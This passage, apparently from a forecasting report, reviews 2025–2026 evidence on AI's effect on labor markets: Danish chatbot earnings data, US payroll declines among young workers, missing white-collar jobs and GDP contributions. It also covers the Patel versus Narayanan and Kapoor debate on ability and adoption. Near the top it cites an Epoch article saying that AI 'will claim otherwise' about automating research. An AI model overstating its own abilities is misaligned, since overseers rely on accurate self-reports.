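Hong's result also matters for the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The two models named in her title had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the project used in its August revenue method and one of its November extrapolations. If the best models on the index still can't plan and finish research work to an employer's standard, gains on the index may overstate gains in research. Epoch's tasks are closer to AI research than freelance design is, but they come from a small research organization,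 not a company training AI models. In October, David Owen and Lynette Bye asked in an article for Epoch AI whether AI could yet automate AI research and development, and answered in the subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

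## Flat labor statistics: missing ability or slow adoption

Epoch's tests measured how well AI does predefined tasks. Employment, earnings and output figures cover the whole economy, and through 2025 they showed little sign of AI. If that was because AI could not yet do most jobs, forecasters who expected rapid automation had a reason to move their dates later, but forecasts of AI's ability did not need to change if firms were slow to use AI that already worked.

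### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), the most detailed study to find no effect, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Working with Statistics Denmark, the researchers invited 115,000 people to each of two rounds, in late 2023 and late 2024. In the second round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. The researchers matched the answers to monthly official records of pay and hours.

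Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how two groups changed:

effect = (change for chatbot users) − (change for non-users)

If users' earnings rose 5% after ChatGPT's launch and non-users' earnings also rose 5%, the estimated effect is zero, even if users had always earned more. The estimates were close to zero for earnings and hours in all 11 occupations. The 2025 version ruled out effects larger than 1%. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a revision published in March 2026, rules out only effects larger than 2%.

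Slow adoption is a poor explanation for this result. Most employers in these occupations had some chatbot initiative. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 28% used one daily. The estimated effects were still zero, even for daily users and for workplaces that had taken all three steps. The benefits were small. Humlum and Vestergaard reported in 2025 that users saved 3% of their time on average, a speedup of about 1.03 times. Workers estimated these savings themselves, and METR's developer trial suggests that people overestimate them.

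Small time savings may not show up in pay records. In the survey, 85% of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. With a 3% saving and an earnings effect below 1%, less than a third of the gain could have reached workers' pay. However, Humlum and Vestergaard found changes in the work itself. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI without encouragement from their employer, and 17% had done so where the employer had an initiative. Users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but there were too few of them to move the average.

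The study's pay records end in December 2024, before METR's first trial began and before most programmers had tried coding agents. Its comparison of users and non-users also can't detect a change that affects both groups equally. If chatbots led clients to commission less writing, all writers might lose income equally, and the estimated effect would still be zero.

### The mix of occupations and the youngest workers

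In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, asked whether Americans were moving between occupations unusually fast. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and two colleagues used a dissimilarity index, which is normally calculated as

D = ½ Σ |sᵢ(now) − sᵢ(then)|

Here sᵢ is the share of all workers in occupation i. A value of 5% means 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. The team found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that this began before AI was widely used. Employment and unemployment showed no clear relation to how exposed an occupation was to AI. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, members of the team described a labor market that had been broadly stable in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. Traders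 Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, a second-hand account from 2026, reports similar results.

An index of this kind can miss a large effect on a small group. If an occupation with 1% of all workers lost a fifth of its jobs, and the displaced workers spread across other occupations, D would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

That is why a contrary finding from August 2025 attracted so much attention. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to others, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this decline. In the November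 version, they estimated the decline at 16% and found it mainly where AI replaces human work rather than assisting it.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed Danish occupations. But they also had data on which firms had adopted chatbots, and those firms had not cut young workers' employment more than other firms had. Either something other than AI caused the Danish decline, or AI affected hiring at firms that had not adopted it, perhaps because managers expected to need fewer juniors. The Danish data can't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody had linked the American payroll data to firms' AI use in the same way.

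Studies using other data reached different results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in exposed occupations and unemployment barely changed. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, associated AI with a shift towards younger, less educated workers. This is nearly the opposite of the payroll result, though their estimates depended on how they set up the model.

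### What the 2026 figures added

By June 2026 the gap for young workers was wider. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put it at 19%, compared with 15% a year earlier by the same measure. The 13% and 16% in their earlier papers came from a different calculation, so the series 13, 16, 19 exaggerates how steadily the gap grew. The new figure comes from two simple changes since November 2022. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations fell about 11%, and employment of the same age group elsewhere grew about 10%:

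1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

More than half of the gap comes from a fall in the exposed occupations, and the rest from growth elsewhere. Firms mostly stopped hiring young people rather than dismissing them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the result without claiming that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the difference in trends began before people used generative AI widely. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Their estimates now depend more on the exact method than before when they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring. In February, they addressed the most common rival explanation, interest rates. Since then the gap has kept widening, well after rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

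Official data on new graduates show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates from the majors most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

The largest estimate of missing white-collar jobs came in November 2026 from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the two groups extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. The trend implies about 33.4 million jobs, but the actual number is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while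 the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

Most of the missing jobs were thus never created. White-collar employment would have had to rise by 800,000 from its April 2023 level to meet the trend, so the estimate of missing jobs depends heavily on whether the old trend would have continued. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap. The start date also counts against AI as the main cause of the early decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and the best AI had a time horizon of minutes. AI is a more plausible cause of the weakness in 2025 and 2026.

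| Source | What it measures | Latest data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Earnings and hours in 11 Danish occupations | December 2024 | No effect; more than 2% ruled out |
| Yale Budget Lab, first report | Mix of US occupations | Summer 2025 | No clear link to AI |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% below less exposed peers |
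| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | US white-collar employment | 2026 | 1.5 million below trend |

A review in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concluded that the evidence was inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups were premature. That is a reasonable judgment about causes. But by late 2026 the American figures for young white-collar workers were no longer flat, though those for the labor market as a whole still were.

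### Output and productivity

AI raised US output in 2026 mainly because companies were spending so much on it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy, which has 284 equations. Spending on data centers and the equipment in them was about 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP) above its earlier trend by the third quarter. Furman assumed that three quarters of this was imported, and imports don't add to American output:

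1.3% × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.3%

The full simulation also gives about 0.3%. Including the stock market boom's effect on spending raises this to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

A year earlier, Furman had become known for a much more dramatic number. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his calculation that US growth in early 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without investment in data centers and information technology. That calculation simply subtracted this investment from the total. The newer one estimates what the economy would have done without the boom, allowing for imports and for the lower interest rates that would have helped other sectors.

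Neither number measures whether AI helps people get more work done. Furman left productivity out of the simulation and thought the signs of a productivity gain were "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, concluded that the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* likewise argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. In July 2026, economists writing for the Federal Reserve noted that financial markets were reacting strongly to AI news while output and labor data showed few signs of a broad transformation.

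### Patel's case that ability is missing

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, attributes AI's weak effect on labor statistics to limits in its abilities. He made the argument in June 2025 in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* and refined it that December in *Thoughts on AI Progress*.

In December Patel argued that an AI really equivalent to a human worker would spread through firms faster than human employees do. It could read a company's files and messages within minutes, and a firm could copy everything one AI employee had learned to the next. Hiring people is risky because employers can't be sure how good they are, whereas every copy of a proven AI would be equally good. Firms hire people constantly despite the risk and expense, so he expected them to hire AI at least as readily.

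He then pointed out that AI companies' revenue was a tiny fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn worldwide each year. If firms would buy AI labor as soon as it was good enough, low sales mean it isn't good enough. He called the slow-diffusion explanation "cope" for missing capabilities.

Patel illustrated the missing ability with his own attempts to get models to rewrite transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated the results about five out of ten, but the bigger problem was that they did not improve. A human editor learns an employer's preferences over months and notices small mistakes, whereas a model begins each session without what it learned in the last. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once, then replacing them with a new student who gets written notes on what went wrong. He thought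 that if AI progress stopped completely, existing models would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar employment.

In June he gave even odds that AI could do a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing missing invoices, and that by 2032 it could learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. In December he expected AI companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year, but he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. That range, 2030 to 2035, includes his earlier date, so the weak economic effects of late 2025 confirmed his forecast and did not change it.

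The first step of Patel's argument is the easiest to challenge. A person who makes an expensive mistake can be sued, dismissed or retrained, and employers already have rules for that. They need new rules for AI, covering who is liable, what data it may see and who checks its work. The step also applies only to AI that can replace a whole worker. If an AI can do 60% of a job, it has to share the work with people, and the firm has to redesign the job. Low revenue could therefore mean that AI lacks the ability, as Patel thinks, but it could also mean that firms had not yet redesigned jobs.

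### Narayanan and Kapoor's case that adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They argue that AI's economic effects will take decades to arrive, as those of electricity and the internet did, because developing capable AI is only the first of several slow steps.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates four stages: inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, people deciding to use those products, and organizations changing how they work to get the benefit. Benchmarks measure only the first. Turning a method into a product is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Their example is a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals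 it missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly predicted what the doctor already knew.

They gave little weight to how many people had tried AI. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also thought regular use would not raise productivity much without reorganization. Electricity had still done little for productivity nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained much from it only after managers rebuilt them around many small motors and retrained their workers.

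Their follow-up the next month, *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, applied this to forecasts. It argued that crossing any ability threshold a forecaster might choose would have no sudden economic effect, since the complementary changes would still take years. On this view, flat labor statistics are almost no evidence of when AI will reach a given level, because they would be flat whether or not AI had already reached it.

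Electricity is an imperfect precedent because factories had to be physically rebuilt to use it, whereas a firm can give staff a new AI model in a day. AI may also help firms redesign their work. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the *AI 2027* forecasters, similarly objected that doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots on their own initiative, in fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expected caution to slow adoption. The Danish results limit how much that objection proves, since many people there also used chatbots and their earnings and hours did not change.

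### How the two views fared in 2026

Neither side published a numerical forecast for the 2026 labor market. The closest thing to a dated prediction was Patel's response to two Anthropic researchers, who had told him that by the end of 2026 an AI might do a person's taxes by working through websites, emails and receipts. He doubted it, partly because there was much less training data for computer use than for text. Epoch's November tests of real work support his caution. None of the six models met the standard for an employee, though they were far better than the models he had complained about.

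The Remote Labor Index complicates Patel's case. Scores on it rose steeply within about a year, and the models' makers did not credit the gains to any solution to on-the-job learning. So for self-contained projects, much of the missing ability was something other than learning on the job. He can reply that these projects come with complete instructions, which new employees usually lack.

His claim about how fast firms buy AI held up in one respect. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, once its coding agent became useful, and no generation of managers had to retire first. Anthropic also reorganized its own research around AI quickly enough for METR to measure the result within two years. Both facts are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the normal-technology view. But AI companies and programmers probably adopt AI faster than anyone else. Carollo and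 colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that most American firms were not using AI intensively, if at all.

The decline among young workers gives each side some support. If AI caused it, labor effects arrived within four years, sooner than electricity's example suggests. The pattern is also consistent with Patel's diagnosis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young people in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from practice. An AI that has learned from written material but can't learn on the job would compete with the first group and not the second.

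On balance, Patel's explanation fits the Danish evidence better, because workers who used chatbots daily with their employers' support saw no effect on their pay or hours. The case for slow adoption became stronger during 2026, as AI got much better at producing finished professional work and most firms still barely used it. The latest payroll data end in June, before the best-scoring model on the Remote Labor Index came out in November, so no labor statistic yet covers the AI that made the largest gains.

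### Why employment is missing from the models

This evidence could hardly change the formal models' forecasts. The AI Futures Model has no variable for employment in the wider economy, so it gives the same date for the Automated Coder whether white-collar employment is rising or falling. Kwa's model has no such variable either. GATE includes output and wages, but its result depends mostly on how much computing power automation needs.

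The milestone is also too small to show up in the statistics. If an AI company reached it and dismissed 5,000 programmers, white-collar employment in the United States would fall by about 0.016%, far less than it varies in an ordinary month. The effect would be visible in the national figures only after other firms had done the same.

The wider economy can affect these dates in one way, through AI companies' spending on chips. The companies fund that spending with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue. If customers stopped finding AI useful, computing power would grow more slowly and the milestone would come later. The AI Futures Project's August revenue method uses this kind of evidence, and Erdil built his whole forecast on it. But both rely on sales, and a company can buy a lot of AI without changing how many people it employs.

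### A fair target or a way to avoid the test

Some forecasters choose a milestone inside an AI company because they expect AI to speed up AI research first, and they worry about what a company could build with it before anyone outside notices. They should therefore not expect early warning from the labor market. Greenblatt applied this reasoning in April 2026, when he moved his forecast dates earlier despite seeing few effects on employment.

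The two camps agree on part of this. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk magazine. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI, if it arrived soon, would not be normal. If both sides expect ordinary labor statistics until then, such statistics can't favor either one. The forecasters' choice is therefore consistent, but their most public disagreement can't be tested publicly until late in AI's development.

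An internal milestone is also harder for outsiders to check than employment figures. A company's choice between losing its programmers and losing its AI is hypothetical, and the people best placed to predict it work there. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate something less demanding, and readers still can't see most of the evidence. Employment figures are crude, but governments publish them every month and AI companies can't redact them.

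The objection is stronger for later milestones. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match experts in law, medicine and management too. Lifland set his AGI date earlier than his model's partly because he expected automation of the wider economy to speed up the last stage, and economic data bear on that expectation. Tadepalli's concern about the same stage is that AI will need slow work outside the laboratories, which field data could also help settle. Patel's 2032 date concerns any white-collar job, and a labor market that looked ordinary well after 2032 would count heavily against it.

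Forecasters who use an internal milestone can still make their forecasts testable against public data by writing down what they expect along the way. *AI 2027* did this with its scenario for late 2026, in which AI has begun to take some jobs, the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, and people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. The payroll data match the predicted job disruption reasonably well, although the decline among young workers extends beyond programming. They offer less support for the predicted high earnings, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of the adjustment so far had been in employment rather than base pay.
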